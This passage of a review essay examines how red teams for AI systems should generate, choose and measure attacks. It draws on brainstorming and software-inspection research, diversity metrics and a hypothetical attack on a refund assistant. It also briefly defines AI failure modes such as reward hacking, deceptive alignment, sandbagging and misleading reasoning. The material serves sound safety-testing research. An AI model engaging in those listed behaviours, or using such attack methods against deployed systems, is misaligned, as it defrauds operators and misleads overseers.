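Nominal groups had three times as many high-quality ideas to choose from, yet their favourites were no better than those of interactive groups. Neither kind of group chose favourites that differed significantly from the average idea on its list, so a random draw would have done about as well. The number of high-quality ideas a group generated barely correlated with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of its favourites. The students still rated their satisfaction with the selection process at 7 or more out of 9 on average.

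One possible explanation is that nobody had told the students what to look for. In a second experiment, Rietzschel gave 30 students lists of other people's ideas and asked them to pick the best four. He told half of them to choose by originality and feasibility. Those students said they had paid more attention to originality, but they chose no better than the other half, and neither group's picks were better than the average idea on their lists. Attachment to their own ideas can't explain this result, because the ideas were other people's.

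Students in both halves also said they had picked ideas that they would like to see carried out and that addressed problems they had met themselves. They may have chosen well by that standard. "No better than chance" means that their choices did not match the rater's scores, and a red team whose testers choose by instinct could have the same mismatch. The review *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports a more specific bias found in later research, which is that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

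Rietzschel describes a more encouraging experiment by Putman and Paulus, in which members of nominal groups generated ideas alone, then met and chose five from their combined list. They chose more original ideas than groups that had worked together throughout. Faure used a similar procedure and found no difference.

### Does it help to separate generating from choosing?

The Amsterdam experiment also tested whether groups do better when they treat generating and choosing as separate tasks. Half the groups received the instructions for choosing only after they had finished generating ideas. The other half received all the instructions at the start, for a single task.

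Interactive groups produced more ideas per minute with separate tasks (1.34) than with a single task (0.78). People working alone produced fewer with separate tasks (1.79) than with a single task (2.20), although the evidence for this difference was weaker. Rietzschel suggests that the single task made the coming choice more prominent, which encouraged people to produce plenty of ideas to choose from. In interactive groups, fear of evaluation and waiting for a turn would have cancelled out that benefit.

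The video recordings show that even groups given a single task generated all their ideas first and chose afterwards. The experiment therefore compared stronger and weaker reminders that a choice was coming. It did not directly test a two-phase design against switching back and forth between generating and judging.

### Working alone first, then together

Diehl and Stroebe had proposed that people develop ideas individually before meeting to discuss them. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested such a procedure with 44 students from a product design course. The students worked in groups of four to invent sports products or items for student housing.

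Each student tried two procedures. In the team procedure, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid procedure, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then spent 20 minutes together sharing ideas and developing new ones. In both, the group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. Because the students ranked some ideas before generating others, the experiment tests the effect of working alone first but not of deferring judgment.

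The hybrid procedure produced 28.5 ideas per group and the team procedure 11.8. To measure quality, the researchers asked 41 business students to rate the commercial value of the ideas and 88 potential customers to say how likely they were to buy each product.

| Average rating out of 10 | Hybrid: business value | Team: business value | Hybrid: likelihood of purchase | Team: likelihood of purchase |
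|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Five best ideas according to the raters | 6.03 | 5.18 | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five ideas the students chose | 4.63 | 4.77 | 4.95 | 4.63 |

The hybrid procedure gave the students much better ideas to choose from, but they mostly failed to choose them. The ideas they selected were about as good as the average idea on the list. Among the selected ideas, the hybrid procedure's advantage disappeared for business value and shrank to about a third of its size for likelihood of purchase.

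Girotra and colleagues also compared the students' rankings with the outside ratings. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.18 for the hybrid procedure and 0.08 and 0.10 for the team procedure, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They conclude that hybrid groups are better judges, but the tests they report compare each correlation with zero, not with the other procedure's. It is safer to conclude that both kinds of group judged ideas poorly. Rankings that students made alone predicted the outside ratings better than rankings agreed by a group, so a red team might ask its testers to score ideas privately before discussing them.

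The experiment also examined Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Three coders classified each product in three ways (for example, by type, sport and main benefit) and counted how many of these classifications it shared with the previous idea. The average was 2.41 for the team procedure and 2.20 for the hybrid procedure. The extra similarity did not improve the ideas, and in one analysis it made them worse. For a red team, this is slight evidence that people who talk from the start tend to stay on the same subject.

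### When generating first pays off

A longer list is useful only if the team can pick out the good ideas or try them all. Going by the averages from the Amsterdam experiment, a nominal group would have 57 ideas, 13 of them high-quality, and an interactive group would have 27, four of them high-quality. If each group can follow up ten, how much the nominal group gains from its longer list depends on how well it chooses.

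If each group chooses ten ideas at random, the nominal group can expect about 2.3 high-quality ideas and the interactive group about 1.5. This gap comes from the share of high-quality ideas on each list, which is 23% for the nominal group and 15% for the interactive group. A team that follows up k ideas at random can expect kp high-quality ones, where p is that share, however long the list is. If the groups choose perfectly, the nominal group gets ten high-quality ideas and the interactive group gets four. If they can follow up everything, they get 13 and four.

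Most real choices fall somewhere between random and perfect. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the team's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, the idea the team scores highest will, on average, beat the average idea by r times as much as the true best idea does. Going from 27 ideas to 57 raises the expected quality of the true best idea from about 2.0 to 2.3 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.16, close to what Girotra and colleagues found, the expected quality of the team's top choice rises only from about 0.32 to 0.37 standard deviations above average.

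Unlike the students, who could only guess which products would sell, the refund testers can run an attack on a test copy of the assistant and see whether the money moves. Testing is a far better filter than a vote, provided that whoever judges the results does so correctly. If each test takes little time and effort, the team should generate a long list of attacks and try them all.

If tests are too expensive to try every idea, voting for the most promising ones may do more harm than choosing at random. If the testers prefer feasible ideas to original ones, as people did in the later research, they may keep the familiar gift-card tricks and discard the odd suggestion about delivery dates. Sorting the ideas by kind of failure and testing at least one of each kind would avoid this without anyone having to guess which idea is best.

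## Do the findings hold when people look for faults?

In most brainstorming experiments, participants suggested ideas that nobody could prove right or wrong, such as ways to reduce traffic. A red team's ideas, however, are guesses about how the target behaves. If one of the refund testers thinks the assistant will refund a cancelled order twice, the tester can find out by trying it.

Red teamers also learn about the system while they are still searching. After a dozen attempts, they may have learned that the assistant looks up every order number but never checks who placed the order. This rules out some ideas and suggests others, such as changing the delivery address on a stranger's order. A tester in a separate room would not hear about this, so working apart might hurt a red team more than it hurts a group thinking about traffic.

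### Brainstorming when evidence narrows the options

McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, studied brainstorming in a rule-induction task, in which people use evidence to work out a hidden rule. Many rules are possible at first, but fewer fit the evidence after each trial. The refund testers would face a similar task if they wanted to know what makes the assistant ask for a supervisor's approval. The trigger could be the sum, the product or the customer's history, but after twenty test refunds only one or two explanations might still fit.

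People worked in groups of four, either nominal or interacting. Some groups brainstormed early in the task, some late, and some not at all. Nominal groups did better at brainstorming, as they usually do. As McGlynn and colleagues had predicted, the nominal groups' advantage was smaller late in the task, when people had much more evidence to consider.

A calculation shows one way it could happen. In the earlier example of 100 possible ideas, four people working apart would list about 59. If talking in a group halved each person's chance of thinking of any one idea, from 20% to 10%, they would list about 34. Now suppose the evidence leaves only ten explanations, and each person's chance of thinking of any one of them rises to 60% alone and 30% in a group. Four people would list 9.7 working apart and 7.6 working together. The share of ideas lost by talking falls from 42% to 22%, because when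 few possibilities remain, someone else will usually think of whatever one person misses.

Brainstorming generally did not help people find the rule. The one exception was that interacting groups proposed more correct rules if they brainstormed early than late. This is weak support for generating ideas before much evidence has come in, because it is a single difference in an otherwise negative result. Members of both kinds of group still believed that brainstorming worked better in a group than alone.

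In *Convergent or Divergent Problem Space Search*, Fiore and Schooler found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments. Individuals searched more broadly than groups when a problem was open-ended or poorly structured, but the two searched equally well when it was well structured and had a constrained solution. If red teaming follows the same pattern, the refund testers would gain most from working apart at the start, when they know little about the assistant.

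### Software inspections with and without meetings

Software inspection is closer to red teaming, because reviewers look for real faults in a design, a requirements document or code. Traditionally, each reviewer reads the document alone, then the team meets to go through it, and the author repairs the faults. Many developers thought the meeting was essential because they expected reviewers to notice faults together that they had missed alone.

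In 1993, Lawrence Votta tested this belief in a study of design inspections at AT&T. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that reviewers discovered only about 5% of the faults during the meeting and had noticed the rest beforehand. But a later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company found an average of 33%. Many of those meetings uncovered nothing new, while others accounted for as much as 80% of the faults.

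The difference may partly reflect what reviewers did before they met. Some developers searched for faults alone and used the meeting to report them, while others read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it and searched for faults in the meeting. A meeting also gives everyone a second look at the document, so people might have found the same faults by rereading it alone. In the 40% of code inspections for which McCarthy and colleagues had suitable notes, only 30% of the faults first found in meetings came up during or just after a visible group discussion.

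McCarthy and colleagues ran an experiment to compare holding a meeting with taking a second look. Working in teams of three, 21 graduate students inspected requirements documents for two systems, a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, and had planted none of them. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours.

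| Method | Water-level document: faults found | Cruise-control document: faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone without noting faults, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 inspection) | 15% (4 inspections) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 inspection) | 23% (2 inspections) |
| Search alone, then search alone again | 47% (4 inspections) | 42% (1 inspection) |

Teams that never met found the largest share of faults in both documents. Across both, they found 46% on average, compared with 23% for teams that searched alone and then met, and 19% for teams that searched only during the meeting. These averages exaggerate the difference, because four of the five inspections without meetings used the water-level document, in which teams found a larger share of the faults whatever their method. Half of the figures in the table are each based on a single inspection.

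Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that teams without meetings again found more faults when the experiment grew to include 27 professional developers. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in the first phase, when everyone searched alone. The gap appeared in the second phase, when people who searched alone a second time found more new faults than people who met.

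Meetings might still be worthwhile if they exposed kinds of fault that individuals miss. *A Family of Empirical Studies* checks this for each fault in the water-level document. The 2010 slides report that teams with meetings found five of the 42 faults more often than teams without, but only one of the differences was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance with 42 comparisons.

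*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort, but the number of faults found did not differ significantly. Participants still preferred reviews with meetings. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* reanalysed Porter's and Johnson's experiments using a common framework and found many similarities between their results.

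These experiments test a procedure much like the one Diehl and Stroebe recommended. They support working alone first, but suggest that a team whose only goal is to find more faults should spend the remaining time on another solo search.

### What meetings remove

Johnson and Tjahjono found that reviews with meetings were significantly better at removing false alarms, which are reported faults that aren't real. In Porter's experiment, the teams without meetings produced the most false alarms. The longer list therefore takes more work to check.

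Meeting can also lead a team to drop real faults from its list. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* examines 31 teams that inspected a requirements document, and compares each team's pooled individual findings with the list it reported after meeting. The pooled lists contained significantly more real faults at every severity level. Since the same people produced both lists, the teams must have dropped more real faults in their meetings than they added. The loss may be small, however. McCarthy and colleagues found that the students who searched alone and then met dropped only about 5% of the faults they had already found.

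Inspectors can't run a requirements document to see what happens, so they need another way to settle disagreements. The refund testers can test their ideas, so they have less need for a meeting to remove false alarms. A meeting might be more useful when a failure is a matter of interpretation, such as whether the assistant gave a customer misleading advice.

### Giving each person something different to look for

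Reviewers with identical instructions may all find the same obvious faults and miss the same others. To test whether giving reviewers different instructions helps, Porter, Votta and Basili divided 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers into 23 teams of three. Some reviewers searched however they liked, and some used a general checklist. Others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault, and each team member had a different scenario. The scenarios covered inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

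Porter and Votta report that the scenario teams found more faults than teams that used checklists or searched as they liked. Reviewers with a scenario were better at finding the faults it covered and no worse at finding others. The checklist teams did no better than the teams that searched as they liked.

This inspection experiment comes closest to choosing goals first. The refund team could similarly ask one tester to look for refunds to the wrong person, another for late refunds and another for double refunds. But the scenarios in the experiment also included instructions on how to search, so the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than the division of labour.

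The results also depended partly on who did the searching. In a study of 88 code inspections at Lucent, a telecommunications company, Porter and colleagues randomly varied the number of reviewers and teams. Inspections with two reviewers were no less effective than those with four. The size and function of the code and the choice of reviewers together explained about half of the variation in results, while the organisation of the inspection explained only 3%. When two teams reviewed the same code, they found few faults in common.

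### Independent evaluators often find different problems

Usability researchers have a similar finding, called the evaluator effect, that people who evaluate the same product using the same method report very different problems. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

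Evaluators can disagree even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four people analyse videos of four sessions in which users tried a product. They reported 93 problems in total, but only 20% were reported by all four people, and 46% by only one. A company that relied on any one of them would have missed many problems that the others reported.

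Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals. Nine watched sessions with a moderator present. On average, each reported 33% of all the problems their group reported, and 50% of those that at least one member considered critical or serious. The other ten watched sessions without a moderator, and their averages were 32% and 40%. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% with a moderator and 30% without were rated critical by at least one person and minor by another.

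If each professional noticed a random third of the problems, two people together would notice about 56% and four about 80%. Some real problems are harder to notice than others, so extra people would add less than this, but one or two testers would still miss a lot. Low overlap between testers also suggests that they may all have missed other problems.

However, low agreement does not prove that everyone is finding real problems. A problem on only one person's list may be a false alarm, or two people may have described the same problem so differently that it looks like two. Hornbæk and Frøkjær studied the second possibility in reports from 50 novice evaluators. Agreement between evaluators averaged about 40%, but individuals, teams and outside experts disagreed fundamentally about which reports described the same problem. A red team that counts failure modes would face the same difficulty.

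### Sharing finds without talking

If people working apart repeat each other's work, a shared list should save time and may help one discovery lead to another. Lowry, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Toward Building Self-Sustaining Groups in PCR-based Tasks through Implicit Coordination*, tested this with students who spent 30 minutes looking for usability faults in a set of web pages. They analysed 107 groups of three or six. Members of some groups kept separate lists, while members of others typed into a shared list but could not discuss it. Judges then checked each report against a master list, adding any real faults it lacked.

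| Average per group | Separate lists | Shared list, same room | Shared list, at a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of three** | | | |
| Distinct real faults | 22.9 | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| Repeats | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| False alarms | 10.3 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| **Groups of six** | | | |
| Distinct real faults | 26.6 | 23.7 | 29.9 |
| Repeats | 38.0 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| False alarms | 33.0 | 19.1 | 22.4 |

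Sharing a list cut the number of repeats by about half or more, but it did not reliably help groups find more real faults. Groups of six working remotely found more real faults than groups of six in the same room, and sharing alone can't explain the difference because both had a shared list.

Lowry and colleagues suggest that the web pages may have had too few obvious faults for sharing to make a difference. People also have to stop searching to read each other's entries, and novices may learn the wrong lesson from each other's false alarms. The results show little sign that finding one fault led people to another, although a misleading button on one page may reveal little about the next. Red teamers may gain more from sharing, since learning that an assistant never checks a customer's identity could expose several failure modes at once.

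The results also show why adding testers does not always add much coverage. Among groups with separate lists, going from three people to six increased the real faults found by only 16% but more than tripled the false alarms. A larger red team may need much more time to judge its ideas, even if it finds only a few more failure modes.

### How human red teams for AI have worked

No published study appears to have compared human teams that red-team AI by generating ideas first and judging them later with teams that do both at once. Researchers have organised red teams in various ways, but comparing those exercises does not test the effect of separating the two steps.

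*STAR* (2024) describes an exercise that divided much of the work into separate jobs. In January 2024, 225 red teamers had 8,360 conversations with a language model. They worked independently, following instructions that a program created by choosing random values for up to five parameters. Annotators then assessed the transcripts, and arbitrators could review the annotators' reasons. The same person could do several of these jobs but never saw the same conversation twice, so nobody formally judged their own attack.

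The red teamers could still see whether an attack was working, because they read the model's replies and decided when to stop. Conversations averaged about 16 turns, so they had many chances to change tactics. Since the exercise combined independent work, instructions set in advance and separate judges, we can't tell from its results what each contributed. A similar exercise could test one of them by showing half of the red teamers the annotators' verdicts as they worked.

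*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an earlier exercise that collected about 40,000 attacks. The researchers sorted the attacks by theme and thought they were more varied than those in another dataset, but the paper gives no measurement of the difference. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies this exercise as individual red teaming and an exercise by Schulhoff and colleagues as team-based. Comparing the two exercises would not show the effect of teamwork, because they used different tasks and target models.

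Deng (2026) notes in *PersonaTeaming* a growing emphasis in research on how red teamers' backgrounds affect their strategies and the risks they uncover. The evaluator effect, in which even people with similar training notice different problems, makes such differences plausible.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people from often-stereotyped groups who tried to get harmful responses from a language model in sessions of about 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Participants rated the effort and mental demand as high, so long sessions may be hard to sustain. Because there was no comparison group, the results do not show whether participants found kinds of failure that other people would have missed.

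Companies also combine people with different roles, such as domain experts, specialist red teamers and users, and give them automated tools. *Organization Matters* (2025) points out that researchers have not fully examined how these people and tools work together in practice. A company therefore has little direct evidence about when its experts should work alone, when they should share their findings, or who should judge the results.

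## How is the variety of a set of attacks measured?

An automated red team can write thousands of attacks, too many to sort by hand, so researchers usually have a program score how varied the attacks are. They use several scores, and which of two sets counts as more varied can depend on the score.

### Counting shared words

The simplest scores compare wording. BLEU, which researchers developed to check machine translations, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. For example, "my parcel never arrived" and "my parcel arrived broken" each contain three two-word sequences and have one in common. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set of n with all the others and takes the average, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets out:

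self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σᵢ BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

According to *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), identical texts score 1 and completely different ones score 0, so a lower score means more variety.

Self-BLEU can detect a system that keeps reusing one template, but it misses paraphrases. If one refund tester tells a hard-luck story in formal English and another tells the same story in slang, their messages may share few words. Self-BLEU would then treat them as different, although both testers use the same tactic to get the same refund. It can also understate variety. The nearly identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found would look repetitive, although they had many different goals.

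### Distances between meanings

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, d, which is 0 for texts whose vectors point the same way and about 1 for unrelated texts.

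Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, define two scores based on these distances. Mean pairwise distance is the average over every pair in the set:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, adding up each pair once

Nearest-neighbour distance takes only the distance from each text to the one most like it:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) × Σᵢ (smallest dᵢⱼ for text i)

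Suppose the refund team has two sets of ten attacks. Set A has five copies each of two unrelated attacks, so the distance between any two attacks in the set is 0 if they are copies of each other and 1 if they are not. Set B has ten different kinds of attack, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others.

Set A has 45 pairs of attacks, of which 25 contain one attack of each kind, so its mean pairwise distance is 25/45, or 0.56. Set B's is 0.50. Set A therefore scores higher, even though it has two kinds of attack and set B has ten.

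*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) places 16 points in a square and finds that the average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, when each corner holds four identical points. Spreading the points evenly over the square lowers the average to 0.71. A red team that tried to maximise this score could end up with many copies of a few extreme attacks.

Nearest-neighbour distance ranks the two sets correctly, at 0 for set A and 0.50 for set B. But adding a copy of each attack to set B would lower its score to 0 too, even though the set would still contain all ten kinds of attack.

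### Effective numbers and clusters

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Calculating it starts with a table, K, of the similarity between every pair of texts, which here is 1 minus their distance. Dividing K by n gives a table whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies in one independent direction. The score is then:

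Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when all n texts are the same, to n, when they are completely unrelated. Set A has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and eight of 0, which gives a score of 2. Set B has one of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, which gives about 5.3. Set B scores below the maximum of 10 because every pair of its attacks has a similarity of 0.5.

The Vendi score also remains sensitive to the number of kinds when there are many. In a very large set divided equally among unrelated kinds, going from 10 kinds to 20 doubles the Vendi score but raises the mean pairwise distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

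However, the Vendi score depends on both the number of kinds of attack and how evenly the attacks are spread among them. Suppose a team makes 91 copies of one attack from set B and keeps one copy of each of the other nine. The new set still has ten kinds, but its Vendi score is about 1.5, lower than set A's. A red team that found ten kinds of attack but used one of them heavily could therefore score lower than a team that found only two.

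A team could instead group similar attacks into clusters and count the clusters. One way is to find the largest number of attacks that are all more than a chosen distance from each other. The result can depend entirely on the distance chosen, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Measure | Set A (2 kinds) | Set B (10 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.50 |
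| Vendi score | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Attacks more than 0.4 apart | 2 | 10 |
| Attacks more than 0.6 apart | 2 | 1 |

Other methods set the boundaries differently. Ibrahim and colleagues divide texts into a fixed number of regions and measure how evenly the texts are spread among them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a count in which a classifier trained on human judgments decides whether two outputs serve the same purpose. This count doesn't require choosing a distance, but its results depend on which outputs the human judges considered the same.

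No practical measure works well in every case. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements: the score should rise when items move further apart, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and not jump when a distance changes slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they checked meets all three. They built two that do, but both take too long to calculate for large sets. The Vendi score fails the first requirement, as *PLDiv* (2026) also reports. In one example with three points, moving one away from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

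### What the embedding treats as similar

All the distance-based scores depend on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With an embedding model for writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. A red team that measured style could get a high score by rewriting one attack in many styles.

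*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares Vendi scores only when they come from the same embedding model. Checking whether a result holds across several embedding models also helps. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) did this for ideas from one language model, using five embedding models, and its main conclusions did not change.

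Such a check would not help if every embedding model missed the relevant difference. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that word overlap and embedding distance do not necessarily capture differences in attack strategy. Damianakis and Psounis add that superficial edits to an attack can inflate embedding distances. This matters most when a system is rewarded for variety, because it may learn to make those edits instead of finding new attacks.

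### Goals, tactics and failures

A score can also measure the wrong kind of variety. The refund team's attacks could use many tactics but share one goal, or use one tactic for many goals. An embedding score of the attacks' text combines both kinds of variety in one number.

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into a grid, with risk categories, such as violent crimes, on one axis and attack styles, such as role play, on the other. One model assigns the risk category after reading the attack and the target's response, and another assigns the style from the attack alone.

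The share of cells filled can still hide whether attacks vary in the harm they cause or only in style. In a grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles, a team that uses ten styles to cause one kind of harm fills 10% of the cells, and so does a team that uses one style to cause ten kinds. Counting the categories and the styles separately would show which team had found more kinds of harm.

He and colleagues measure variety separately for the consequence of an attack, the method and the place where the attacker plants the instructions. Separate measures can show improvements that a count of methods alone would miss. Damianakis and Psounis point out that three defences removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities that He and colleagues' system had found, but none of them reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

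He and colleagues use two scores for each of the three lists. If pₖ is the share of failures in category k, the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − Σ pₖ², the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. Shannon entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and it gives more weight to rare categories. Suppose a team has 100 failures divided equally between two categories, and replaces two from each with four failures that each belong to a different new category. Entropy rises by 28%, but the Gini-Simpson index rises by only 8%. A team looking for rare failures should therefore prefer entropy, or count the categories.

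To measure the variety of failures, a team has to look at what the target did, because a varied list of goals does not guarantee varied failures. A tester who asks for a late refund may instead get the target to reveal another customer's address. Ten different goals may lead to the same failure, or to none.

Embedding the target's replies does not solve this problem. The refund assistant might send the same confirmation after sending a refund to a stranger's card as after paying the same refund twice. The distance between the two replies' embeddings would be 0, although the failures are different. The team would need to check the payment records to tell the failures apart.

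### Filling in a list of categories

Counting categories is easier to understand than measuring distances, but the result depends on the list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which describes a framework from December 2025, uses six categories of threat:

- reward hacking, where the model satisfies the measure of success without doing the real task;
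- deceptive alignment, where it hides its aims or behaves differently when it seems unobserved;
- data exfiltration, where it discloses private or restricted information;
- sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability;
- inappropriate tool use, where it uses tools in ways it has no permission for;
- chain-of-thought manipulation, where it gives reasoning that sounds plausible but is unsound or misleading.

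An automated detector scores every attack and response from 0 to 1 in each category. A category counts as covered if at least one attack scores above that category's threshold:

coverage = (number of categories with at least one score above the threshold) / 6

The researchers gave five methods the same number of queries to an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, and counted the failures that each one found.

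| Method | Confirmed failures | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Published attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| The new framework | 47 | 6 of 6 |

Three methods have perfect coverage of the six categories, although one found more than twice as many failures as either of the others. Its extra failures might include many new kinds or only more examples of the same ones, and the coverage score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

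The list can still show when a search has become too narrow. The framework normally has to satisfy one rule that requires varied attacks and another that requires coverage. Without the coverage rule, it found 44 failures in only two categories, although its diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. Without the diversity rule, that score fell to 0.42, but the failures covered four categories. Diversity and coverage therefore need to be measured separately.

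The choice of list can hide a large difference between teams. In the earlier example, the refund assistant had 25 failure modes, of which Team A found three and Team B found 20. On the list of six, most of these failure modes, such as late refunds and double refunds, would count as inappropriate tool use, and releasing a customer's address would count as data exfiltration. Both teams might therefore score one or two out of six.

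Damianakis and Psounis deal with this by reporting coverage at three levels of detail. Their catalogue divides six classes of attack into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Suppose a red team succeeds with six attacks, one from each class. The same six successes produce three very different scores:

- 100% coverage of classes (6 of 6);
- 18% coverage of techniques (6 of 34);
- 5% coverage of sub-techniques (6 of 132).

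A more detailed list is better at telling methods apart, but small teams can fill only a few of its cells, and judges have more chances to disagree about which cell an attack belongs in. It may also split one failure mode across several cells. A team that wants to fix problems can sensibly use a level of detail at which failures in the same cell are likely to need the same repair.

A filled cell also doesn't show much about how thoroughly the team searched it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, resisted a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one specific technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique, even if some of its successful attacks had used it.

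### Do the scores match human judgment?

Few studies have compared diversity scores with human judgments. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five doctoral students in AI which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. Each student made 100 comparisons without knowing which system had produced which set. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases and mean pairwise distance in 81%. Both did much better than chance, but a gap of about six points is weak evidence that the Vendi score is better.

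The best measure may also depend on the kind of text. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) tests PLDiv, a score based on the geometric shape of the embeddings, against human ratings of 200 sets of responses. Each set has ten responses to the same prompt. PLDiv matched the ratings better than the Vendi score for dialogue replies, but the two were about equally good for stories.

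Neither study used attacks. People who judge research proposals look for different ideas, but a red team wants to know whether two attacks expose different weaknesses, and they may do so even if they look alike to a reader. Human judgments are also expensive, practical only for small sets, and open to influence from how well the texts are written, according to Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*.

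Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data whose variety they controlled. They distinguished three properties: the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are from each other. For each property, they built a series of five datasets in which only that property changed, and checked whether each measure's score moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several others on all three properties. Graph entropy did best overall.

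This is good evidence against relying on mean pairwise distance alone. It is less useful for choosing a replacement, because each dataset had 10,000 items and the real texts were about Wikipedia topics. A red team may have only forty successful attacks, all on the same subject.

### Comparing scores from different red teams

Even a good measure can produce an unfair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. They wrote about success rates, but diversity and coverage scores need to meet the same conditions.

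One study they examined breaks the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. But it generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and counted the most promising one, while the older method had a single response. A team that makes more attempts will also tend to have higher coverage, because a category counts as covered after one success.

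The number of successful attacks also affects the score, because a larger set has more chances to include something unusual. Team A had 500 successes and Team B had 40. Ibrahim and colleagues use rarefaction, which involves repeatedly drawing smaller random samples from a set and scoring each one. The refund team could draw many samples of 40 from Team A's 500 attacks and compare their average score with Team B's.

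The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes with different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail in half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected measured success rates are still 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This could happen if the judge caught 76% of real failures and wrongly flagged 16% of safe responses in the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% in the second.

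Judging mistakes can distort coverage even more. Suppose a target has no failures in one category, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. After 100 attempts, the measured success rate in that category will be about 1%, close to the true rate of 0%. But there is a 63% chance the judge has flagged at least one response, and the category then counts as fully covered.

The category itself may also be badly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another study had used to test for forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A red team could fill that category with attacks without finding any failure the developer would want to fix.

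Coverage is at least easy to check by hand. With six categories, a person needs to confirm only one real failure in each, even if the system has made thousands of attacks.

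## Do language models produce a wider range of ideas when they work apart?

People list more ideas when they work apart, mainly because nobody has to wait for a turn. Language models don't have this problem, because a program can run a hundred sessions at once or hold each message until a model is ready to read it. Whether models benefit from working apart depends much more on how often separate sessions produce the same idea.

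### Why copies of one model repeat each other

A language model gives every possible continuation of a text a probability and then picks one partly at random. If the refund team opens ten fresh sessions with the same prompt, all ten start from the same probabilities. The most probable ideas will keep coming up because each session runs without the others' output.

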